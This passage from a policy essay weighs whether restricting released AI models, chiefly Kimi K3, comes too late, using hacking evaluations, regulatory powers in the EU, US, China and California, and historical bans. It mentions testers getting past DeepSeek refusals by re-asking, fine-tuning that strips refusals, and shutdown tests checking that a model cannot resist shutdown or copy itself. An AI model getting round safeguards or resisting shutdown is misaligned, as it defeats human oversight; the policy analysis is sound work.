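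AISI warns that these results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. It also does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A newer estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened after July.

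A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much the leading models improved in that time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay six months behind, the models they trail will soon be able to attack much better-defended networks than The Last Ones.

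### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, whose release prompted July's open letter in defence of open weights, is close to the frontier on many general benchmarks, and anyone can download it. Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 as a hosted service and published the weights afterwards. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description page, it has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and activates 104 billion of them at a time. The inactive ones still take up memory. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the model needs at least

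2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

Thunder Compute, a cloud-computing company, puts the model's actual size at about 1.56 terabytes. A standard Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take about 20 of them.

Few individuals have that much hardware, but a state or a large company does, and a well-funded criminal group could probably rent it. Everyone else can pay for hosted access. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a user sends and $15 per million that the model produces. This is roughly half the price of some American competitors, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*. The hardware barrier may also be temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier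 performance within a year.

AISI tested K3's hacking ability together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had already judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. The table combines the assessment's results with figures from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

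| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The scores in the first row give credit for partial progress, and K3 scored a little under half as high as the American models. But K3 never gained full control, the most dangerous outcome, while the American models did so for about half of the flaws. K3's lack of success in 41 tries is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.

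The American models were tested with their main safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a hacker who cannot get past an American model's safeguards, the weaker K3 may be more useful. K3's need for expensive hardware also protects less than it seems to, at least against hacking, if the hosted version will carry out attacks.

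UK AISI and CAISI ran only a small selection of tests, all on hacking, and describe the results as preliminary. The claim that a hosted model's filter on questions about pathogens is pointless because K3 is free to download would need separate evidence of what K3 can do in biology.

The Decoder suggests one reason why K3's general ability might be a poor guide to its dangerous abilities. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distillation, in this case training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained few examples of advanced hacking. The accusation and the explanation are both unproven. If they are right, safeguards on a hosted model also slow the spread of its dangerous abilities to rival models.

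### Tests that make the gap look small

By late 2026 some tests suggested that open models had almost caught up with restricted ones at hacking. Vals, a company that evaluates AI systems, had models break into simulated company networks. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which is available only through a restricted programme, met about 81 per cent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model. The gap in performance was wider in the harder scenario, where a model had to get through one company's network to reach another's. The OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and the DeepSeek model met 21.

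The share of objectives met also gives partial credit. Two models with similar scores may differ greatly in how often they complete an attack if the last few objectives are the hardest and the attack fails without them. On The Last Ones, K3 completed more than half of the steps on average but finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models finished it six or seven times.

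In another test, the Israeli security firm A Security planted flaws in web applications and compared two Chinese open-weight models with five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, finding 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* (November 2026).

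But A Security gave every model the same 100 leads to follow, and its cost figures exclude the cost of finding them. The models also ran inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents. The test is therefore good evidence that a cheap open model can follow up leads inside a system built by specialists, but much weaker evidence that it could find the flaws alone. A Security also has a commercial interest in showing that its system works well with cheap models.

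A simple example shows how much a lead can matter. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small blocks of code), and one of them has a serious flaw. A model notices the flaw 90 per cent of the time when it reads that function, but also reports a flaw in 5 per cent of the sound ones. If a tester shows it only the flawed function, it succeeds nine times in ten. If it has to search the whole program, it also raises

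9,999 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms,

and someone has to check them all. A better model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would raise only about ten. The two models would get the same score on the easy test, even though only the second would be much use to an attacker with limited time.

This distinction is central to the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview. After Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, critics questioned whether its security findings were exceptional, since small open models might be able to reproduce them. Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs to find a weakness and to build an exploit that uses it, and that Anthropic claimed large improvements in both abilities. A small model that identifies a flaw when someone gives it the faulty code shows that recognising the flaw does not take a frontier model, but it has not reproduced the search or the exploit. Even that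 limited ability could be worrying, because an attacker might combine a cheap model with another way of choosing where to look.

A fair test of the search would give the small models the whole program without hints and count their false alarms. The evidence on exploits is better. Epoch gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. Outside checks like this one are valuable because both sides of such a dispute can have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is exceptional, while a security company whose product runs on cheap models benefits if they believe it isn't.

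### Common errors

Using published information often takes skill that few people have. When a software company publishes a security fix, anyone can read it and work out roughly where the flaw was, but few people could turn that knowledge into an attack before users install the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could supply that skill. Working from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, it produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Models may not yet be able to supply the skill needed in biology, since most novices in the laboratory trial failed even with AI.

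A second error is to treat one success as a reliable capability. K3's single success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Retrying is also cheap. A full run cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms. In a defended network, a failed attempt may alert people who can stop the next one, so an attacker with an unreliable model is much less likely to succeed there than in the simulation.

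A model may also do less for a beginner than it does for an expert. The government testers chose the target, gave the model access to the network and told it what to do. A Security's specialists had built the system around the models they tested. A beginner who downloads the same weights has none of this. But some steps need no expertise. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again. An expert can also turn his methods into a program that beginners can run, which could quickly remove most of the need for skill. Anyone who claims that a capability is available to everybody should therefore be able to point to such a program, or to a trial in which people without expertise succeeded.

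## Choosing a restriction and the power to impose it

How people get a dangerous capability largely determines which restrictions are still possible. A provider that hosts its own model can do anything from blocking a few questions to switching the model off, but most of these measures don't work on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The table lists seven restrictions, roughly from mildest to most severe.

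| Restriction | On a hosted model | On an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one function | Works, apart from jailbreaks | Works on copies that companies host, but users can remove it from their own |
| Limiting volume | Works, unless users open many accounts | Works only on hosted copies |
| Admitting only vetted users | Works | Works only before the weights are public |
| Barring a use by law | Works on people who fear the penalty | Works on people who fear the penalty |
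| Removing copies from hosting sites | Relevant only if outside companies host the model | Hinders newcomers, but not people who have a copy |
| Suspension | Works | Stops only the developer's own service and downloads |
| Recall | Works | Cannot reach private copies |

### Blocks, limits and vetting

Blocking one function leaves the rest of the model available. Anthropic's classifiers do this when they stop Fable models from answering advanced hacking requests. A cloud company that runs Kimi K3 for customers could add a similar filter, but someone with enough hardware could run K3 without one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals.

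Limiting volume means capping how much each user can ask of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI already set such caps for subscribers, though mainly to share out computing power. A cap could help against attacks that take many attempts. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, cutting an attacker from ten attempts to two lowers the chance of at least one success from 65 to 19 per cent. But an attacker with five accounts still gets ten attempts. A cap does much less against someone who needs only a few good answers about a laboratory procedure.

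Vetting is a stronger measure, and both companies use it for their best hacking models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 for defensive work, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for approved customers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that there is currently a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give defenders an advantage, and that they should use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

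If open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, vetting customers gives defenders about that much time. The time is worth more if defenders use it to repair the software most people depend on than if approved customers repair only their own. A small hospital that nobody thought to approve may gain nothing directly, but it benefits when a large software company fixes a product it uses.

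### Bans, removals and recalls

A law can ban a use without restricting the underlying model. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that nobody may sell, deploy or use such a system in the EU, and that a company can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The ban applies whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

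A similar ban on using AI to make a pathogen would probably deter few people who are planning mass murder, since they already face the heaviest penalties. It could still deter companies from selling tools for that purpose and give the police grounds to intervene before an attack. Those benefits depend on someone noticing the preparations, which is harder when the attacker runs a model at home.

Authorities can also act on the sites that distribute a model or an app. On the first day of the EU ban, the European Commission sent Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta requests for information about how they were preventing the spread of "nudification" apps, but it did not order them to remove anything. Lawfare describes talk in the United States of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A liability rule could lead the large sites to delete the files without being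 ordered to, because a site that earns little from a free download has little reason to risk a lawsuit.

Suspension means switching a model off for a time, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a committee of British MPs how they would respond to a warning from the security services or AISI. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said the company could halt deployment of a model it controlled, but that it doesn't always have control when someone else provides access. An order to suspend even a closed model may therefore have to cover the cloud companies as well as the developer.

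A recall goes further, since it aims to take the system back from everyone who has it. Recalling a hosted model means shutting it down permanently. A government could also order the recall of an open-weight model, but nobody could fully carry it out.

Most of the options that harm honest users least are therefore unavailable for open-weight models. Once the weights are public, a government can still filter the hosted copies, but to do more it has to choose among laws against users, pressure on distributors and broad bans. This is a good reason to decide about open release separately, because publishing the weights removes most of the gentler ways to correct a mistake.

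### The European Commission's powers

The EU has a law that allows a public body to withdraw a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks. The Commission has been able to enforce this part of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes four powers that build on one another:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information from a provider.
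- Article 92 lets it test a model, or have someone else test it.
- Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, which matters because the Commission may depend on the provider for much of its evidence.

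Before the Commission issues an order under Article 93, it usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider. The provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding. The dialogue gives both sides a chance to find a milder solution than an order, though it could be slow in an emergency. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

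Article 93 is much more useful against a hosted model than an open-weight one, and it covers only the EU. A provider could comply by blocking European users, but attackers who were outside Europe or disguised their location could still use the model.

### Export controls and procurement in the United States

The United States has no federal statute for withdrawing a dangerous AI model from general use, so the government has relied on powers created for other purposes. One is export control, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send a listed technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreign national inside the country can also count as an export. As Khawam explains, the department required a licence in June for any foreign person to access Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled the model for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality.

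The export regulations generally require no licence for published software and technical information, meaning material that anyone can obtain and freely pass on. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of some advanced closed models to the control list but excluded weights that developers had published, as *The open weight paradox* describes. A developer could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

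The exclusion makes some sense, since a licence cannot retrieve what everybody can already download, and controls on publication raise free speech problems. But the same regulations make an exception for certain files used to 3D-print guns, which they control even when someone posts them online. The government could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights, though it would probably have to defend it in court. The exception would also be more effective for models that developers had yet to publish than for those already in circulation.

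Just Security gives two further reasons to doubt that export controls suit open models. Developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access. The controls would also do little to stop people inside the United States from misusing a model, for example to attack a power station, because they can get the model without anyone exporting it.

The government can also refuse to buy a product. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued orders excluding DeepSeek's products from federal procurement and requiring their removal. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the broadest order applies to civilian agencies and also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek's models. Contractors must make reasonable inquiries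 into their supply chains.

These orders leave everyone else free to download DeepSeek's models. The civilian order of 20 October cites technical weaknesses, the company's duty to give the Chinese government certain access, and the intelligence value of the information its products collect. Those reasons may justify keeping a product out of government offices, but they are not evidence that the model could help someone cause mass harm.

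Congress may create a more suitable power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes an outline of a federal bill, released on 19 November, that would let officials stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger". The president could veto the bill, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees some signs that shutdown powers might attract enough votes in both parties to override a veto. He is less sure of this than of support for other measures.

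### China's draft controls on weights

China's government has proposed controls that would apply mainly to the transfer of weights and other core technology. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the core technology of an advanced model, including its weights. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three conditions:

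1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations, a measure of total computation, to train it.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as overall performance, training efficiency or how much people use it.

The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, exceed the second. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so the controls would not cover K3's published weights but would cover a successor of the same size. ChinaTalk points out that this encourages developers to release large models before the rule becomes final. A developer could also design a model with just under two trillion parameters.

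None of the conditions directly measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. Size and general ability are rough proxies for danger, and popularity is a worse one. A smaller model trained on specialist biological data might fall outside the rule even if it were more dangerous than a popular chatbot that the rule covers.

Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry while the draft is pending. The public consultation closed on 15 November. The controls may be lenient. Shivam reports that they would not cover hosted access through apps and websites, and that a ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance for open-source technology once a company applies. If clearance is automatic, the rule would give the government a record of releases without stopping any. One analyst told the South China Morning Post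 that it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice.

### California's proposed shutdown orders

California's government proposed an emergency power in a report of 16 November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state does not have this power, and its legislature would have to pass a bill to create it. Kuang (2026) writes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on a "kill switch" in September, two years after he vetoed a bill that included one.

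According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model, before issuing an emergency order. The order would have to use the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat. It would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

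The developer would have the first chance to act. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would also have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that developers would work out the shutdown procedures with cloud providers, and that independent bodies would test those procedures regularly. The tests would include checking that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to another server. The procedures could include halting training, disabling agents or restricting access, and the state report treats a full shutdown as a last resort.

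The state report also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. The proposal is therefore much better suited to an agent loose on the internet, or a hosted model whose provider won't act, than to an open-weight model that has spread.

The proposal is part of a broader plan in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which also calls for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and a power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, told CalMatters he would move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

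### What a well-made order needs

An order needs a clear trigger, so that developers know what to avoid and a court can tell whether officials had grounds to act. Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, complained in June that the federal government had no such standard. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which he notes does not give OpenAI's views, he argues that a supposedly voluntary federal testing programme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He writes that the government had ended public access to Fable and had apparently got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies, but that not even the administration knew what a developer must do to gain approval. His objection is serious because he accepts that the danger is real. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new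 federal process were still confidential.

California's trigger is public, but the word "imminent" may make it too narrow for the risks that matter most here. In the earlier pandemic example, a yearly chance of 32 in 10,000 amounts to 3,200 expected deaths a year, but the chance on any given day is about one in 114,000, which few judges would call imminent. Emergency powers are designed for an attack that has started or is about to, so a government needs a slower, ordinary power, more like the EU's, for a model that somewhat raises the yearly chance of such an attack.

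A trigger could instead refer to evidence. For example, independent testers might find that novices using the released model, with its safeguards on, complete a dangerous procedure far more often than a comparison group. A fixed test score would be easier to apply, but developers could train their models to stay just under it. The rule could therefore name the kinds of evidence that count and let officials use some judgment, which they would have to explain in writing.

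The order should also be proportionate. One way to check this is to compare each restriction with the next milder one. Suppose a model causes 100 expected deaths a year. A filter would reduce that to 40, and suspending the model would reduce it only to 30, because many attackers would switch to another system. Suspension would save 70 lives a year compared with doing nothing, but the filter alone would save 60. Saving ten more lives may still justify suspension, but those ten, not all 70, should be weighed against what millions of users would lose without the model.

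California's version of this test requires the least restrictive measure that would *remove* the threat. Perhaps no measure would entirely remove the threat from a model with many copies. If legislators kept California's wording, a court might strike down every order, or officials might argue that only the most severe one comes close enough. A better test would be whether a milder measure would achieve nearly as much.

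Developers need a way to appeal, but an order can take effect before the appeal. A British proposal handles the timing differently from California's. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let ministers shut down AI systems or the data centres that host them. Ministers would have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. The government had not endorsed the amendment. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment among the gaps in British safeguards.

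Restricting a system first and hearing the appeal afterwards makes sense when the restriction is easy to reverse but the harm it is meant to prevent is not. A provider can switch a hosted model back on the day it wins in court. This reasoning is weaker when an order makes a company delete its model's weights, or lasts so long that the company's customers leave for good. A court should therefore hear challenges to such orders before they take effect, or within days of their taking effect.

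Finally, an order should specify what would end it. The British amendment would require operators to take measures against the danger and introduce monitoring before they resumed, which gives them something to work towards. California's condition is that the imminent danger has passed, which is clear for a runaway agent but not for a model whose abilities stay the same. For a model that helps with pathogens, the condition might be that independent testers can no longer get the dangerous help by known methods. It should not require that no jailbreak exists, since no provider seems able to guarantee that. An order should also expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it, because an agency that fears blame for lifting a restriction too early may otherwise never decide.

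### Trade and political ends

Even with these conditions, a government might use its powers to protect its own companies or punish a rival. There is already evidence of mixed motives in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) finds the trade argument against open weights more plausible than some others, but still treats it as an argument about trade. These trade concerns are not evidence of how many people a Chinese model might help an attacker kill.

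China's draft has a similar mixture of purposes. ChinaTalk divides the draft's AI controls into those that mainly protect intellectual property, including the controls on frontier models, and those that mainly protect state security. In California, Newsom attacked President Trump when he announced the shutdown proposal, and CalMatters notes that many people expect Newsom to run for president.

An official's mixed motives do not make an order to restrict a model wrong. If the model would help someone start a pandemic, restricting it saves the same number of lives whether the official cares about those lives or about market share. But motives affect how much to trust the official's account of the danger. An official who wants to keep out a competitor has a reason to exaggerate the threat, to choose a ban where a filter would be enough, and to keep the ban after the danger has passed.

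A fair check is whether the order would also cover a domestic model with the same dangerous capability and equally weak safeguards. If it would not, the government should explain the difference, and sometimes it can. For example, a Chinese company's duty to give its government access is relevant to whether American agencies should use its products, but has little bearing on whether the model can help an attacker design a virus. Outsiders need published reasons to apply this check, and Crowell & Moring note that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence gave no detailed reasons for their DeepSeek orders.

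A government can publish the capability it is worried about, the kind of test it relied on and the condition for lifting the order. It can be justified in keeping a jailbreak or a laboratory method secret, because publishing it could teach attackers how to use the model, but a judge and independent testers can examine the secret evidence in private. If officials then offer to drop the order in exchange for lower tariffs, with no change to the model or its safeguards, it is hard to believe that safety was their main reason for imposing it.

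## Estimating what a restriction would still prevent

Even when we know which restriction is possible and who could impose it, we still have to estimate how much harm it would prevent. People who say "too late" think the answer is almost none. In his column for Mint, V. Anantha Nageswaran writes that a file on 10,000 computers can't be recalled. Anyone who wanted to misuse Kimi K3 has had months to download it, and anyone who didn't download it can get a copy from someone who did. Copies also don't wear out. A ban would therefore mainly restrict people who obey bans, including defenders, and would hardly hinder attackers. Nageswaran adds that it would hand the technology back to a few large companies and their governments.

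The strength of this objection depends on two numbers. Let *D* be the expected deaths a year from misuse of the system, and *c* the share of that danger that comes from attackers who have a copy or would still get one. Let *r* be the other attackers' chance of success with the best substitute, as a fraction of their chance with the system. The restriction then prevents

*D* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*)

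deaths a year. If *D* is 100, *c* is 70 per cent and *r* is 80 per cent, that comes to 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly copies and substitutes together reduce the benefit. With no substitute at all, the same restriction would prevent 30 deaths.

The objection that a restriction comes too late assumes that *c* is close to 1. For a hosted model, *c* is zero unless someone has stolen the weights, so the objection doesn't apply to switching the model off. For an open-weight model, *c* is probably high, at least among people who are seriously planning an attack.

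### An exception for biology

Nageswaran makes an exception to the objection for models that can help design a pathogen, which he would restrict. For most other harms, he wants better security, faster fixes and stronger deterrents. He writes that defenders can block and patch a computer virus, but nobody can do that to a biological virus once it is loose. He then raises a possible reply, that if it is too late to recall the released models, it is too late for biology as well.

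He answers that the released models have permanently lowered the barrier, but each capable new model would lower it further. So he would put conditions on new releases and guard the physical steps, since a model cannot supply synthesised genes, equipment or a sealed laboratory. He wants the limits to be global, like those in the treaty that bans biological weapons.

This is consistent, because he never asks anyone to recall Kimi K3. But he treats biology differently from hacking because a pandemic is worse and harder to undo, which is a point about the balance premise. Being too late doesn't separate the two fields, since K3 is equally beyond recall in both, and conditions on the next model could slow the spread of hacking skills as well as biological ones. In effect, he accepts a restriction that prevents only part of the harm when the harm is terrible enough. He would then need to explain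 why the same reasoning doesn't cover a cyberattack that kills people by leaving a region without power for months, since patching the software would not undo those deaths.

He may also overestimate how much of the barrier has gone. He thinks AI removes the difficulty of laboratory work, but almost all the novices in the 2026 trial failed to complete the core tasks even with AI. If that difficulty still protects people, the next models could weaken the protection further, so conditions on them are worth more than he suggests.

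### Restricting things already in wide use

Governments have often restricted products that millions of people already had. The best-known success is the phase-out of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans that damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to halve the production and consumption of five CFCs, and later strengthened the agreement several times. UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion 2022* confirms that countries have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned ozone-depleting substances.

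Banning the chemicals left much of the existing stock in place. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) reports that the chemicals persist in old building insulation and in landfills. Recovery is also slow, and Meteorological Technology International's *Ozone layer on course to recover in 40 years* gives about 2066 as the date when ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level. The treaty still worked because the damage depends on the total amount of gas released over decades, so stopping new production helped even while the old stock leaked.

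The replacement gases that manufacturers developed, called HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Countries agreed in 2016 to phase those down too, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–11 July 2025* (2025).

Leaded petrol took longer to disappear. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Refiners had other ways to keep engines from knocking. Drivers also burned their remaining leaded fuel within weeks, so emissions stopped soon after sales did.

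Illegal drugs are a closer match for AI misuse, because the people involved are already willing to break the law. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, studied what happened in mid-1995 when the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals for making methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions dropped by 50 per cent, admissions for drug treatment by 35 per cent, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55 per cent.

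The effect soon faded. The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within eighteen. If hospital admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, the total saving would be

½ × 0.5 × 18 = 4.5 months' worth of admissions.

That is a substantial benefit for one operation, particularly since methamphetamine use had been rising. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially. A restriction on AI could similarly reduce use of a model, or even attempts to misuse it, without much reducing the harm that justified the restriction.

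Authorities can repeat a temporary measure. An editorial in the journal Addiction, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), discusses a study of three western states in which rules introduced in 1989, 1995 and 1997 each led to a sharp fall in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions. A fourth rule failed, which the editorial attributes to poor targeting. Results were worse in the Czech Republic, where many people made the drug on a small scale. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds that organised criminals and foreign nationals became more involved in the Czech market, and concludes that such rules do not necessarily reduce the market or the number of poisonings.

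The US government had even less success with encryption software. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the episode in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The government imposed export controls, proposed that encryption products include a back door for officials, and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software. Protesters printed the source code of the RSA encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

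Kimi K3's size is not much of an obstacle to copying it. Its 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for home broadband.

### Leaving existing chemicals alone

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 took nearly the opposite approach. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began its reviews in 1979, and they stayed on sale unless the agency could justify acting against them. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), Government Accountability Office testimony to the Senate, reports that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of them and had banned or limited only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

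The law allowed the EPA to do more, but the burden of proof made this difficult. To require a company to test a chemical, the agency first had to find, among other things, that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people might have substantial exposure to it. Finalising a testing rule could take two to ten years. To restrict the chemical, the agency then had to show that the risk was unreasonable, with evidence strong enough to survive in court. It tried to restrict asbestos in 1989, but a court reversed the rule. GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, a later review by the same office, still counted only five restricted chemicals or groups.

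Companies had to notify the EPA 90 days before they began making a new chemical, and the agency's reviews led to some action on more than 3,600 new chemicals. The contrast with existing chemicals probably has more to do with timing, because a company that has not started production has fewer customers to lose and a stronger reason to cooperate. It is not evidence that new chemicals were more dangerous, since the EPA had little data on them either. The law did not require companies to test a chemical before giving notice.

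In 2016, Congress made it easier to restrict chemicals. By then, the EPA had regulated less than 1 per cent of existing chemicals in 40 years, according to the UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment's *EPA’s failure to properly implement TSCA puts lives at risk*. A law that exempted every AI model already on the market could have a similar result. Some of those models might be harmless, but nobody would have much reason to find out which.

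### Why some restrictions lasted

| Restricted item | Who supplied it | Could users copy it or make it? | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Chemical manufacturers | No | Good for legitimate users | Nearly 99% phased out |
| Leaded petrol | Oil refiners | No | Good for legitimate users | Sales for cars ended, over decades |
| Methamphetamine precursors | Chemical suppliers | Many could make the drug, but few could make its ingredients | Other sources and ingredients | Large effect, mostly gone in 18 months |
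| Encryption software | Any good programmer | Yes, almost free | Equivalent software from elsewhere | Government gave up most controls |

A government can inspect a limited number of factories but not every computer. Refrigerators, cars and drug users also need fresh supplies, so cutting off production eventually affects people who already have some of the product. Someone with a working copy of a model needs only electricity and, perhaps, new hardware.

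Good substitutes can help a restriction or defeat it, depending on whether they do the same harm. Customers wanted CFCs for uses such as refrigeration, so a gas that cooled a refrigerator without damaging the ozone layer satisfied them and solved the problem. Methamphetamine makers wanted ingredients that produced the same drug, so the harm returned when they found substitutes. Similarly, a model that can both write good software and attack a power station is easier to restrict if another model can write good software but cannot carry out the attack, while the restriction is less useful if another model can do both.

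Training a frontier model is more like making CFCs, since it takes a lot of specialised hardware and few organisations can do it, while running a downloaded model is more like using encryption software. The cases therefore suggest that a restriction is more likely to slow the next models than to take back the current ones. But these are only a few famous examples that differ in many other ways, so we cannot derive a percentage for *c* or *r* from them.

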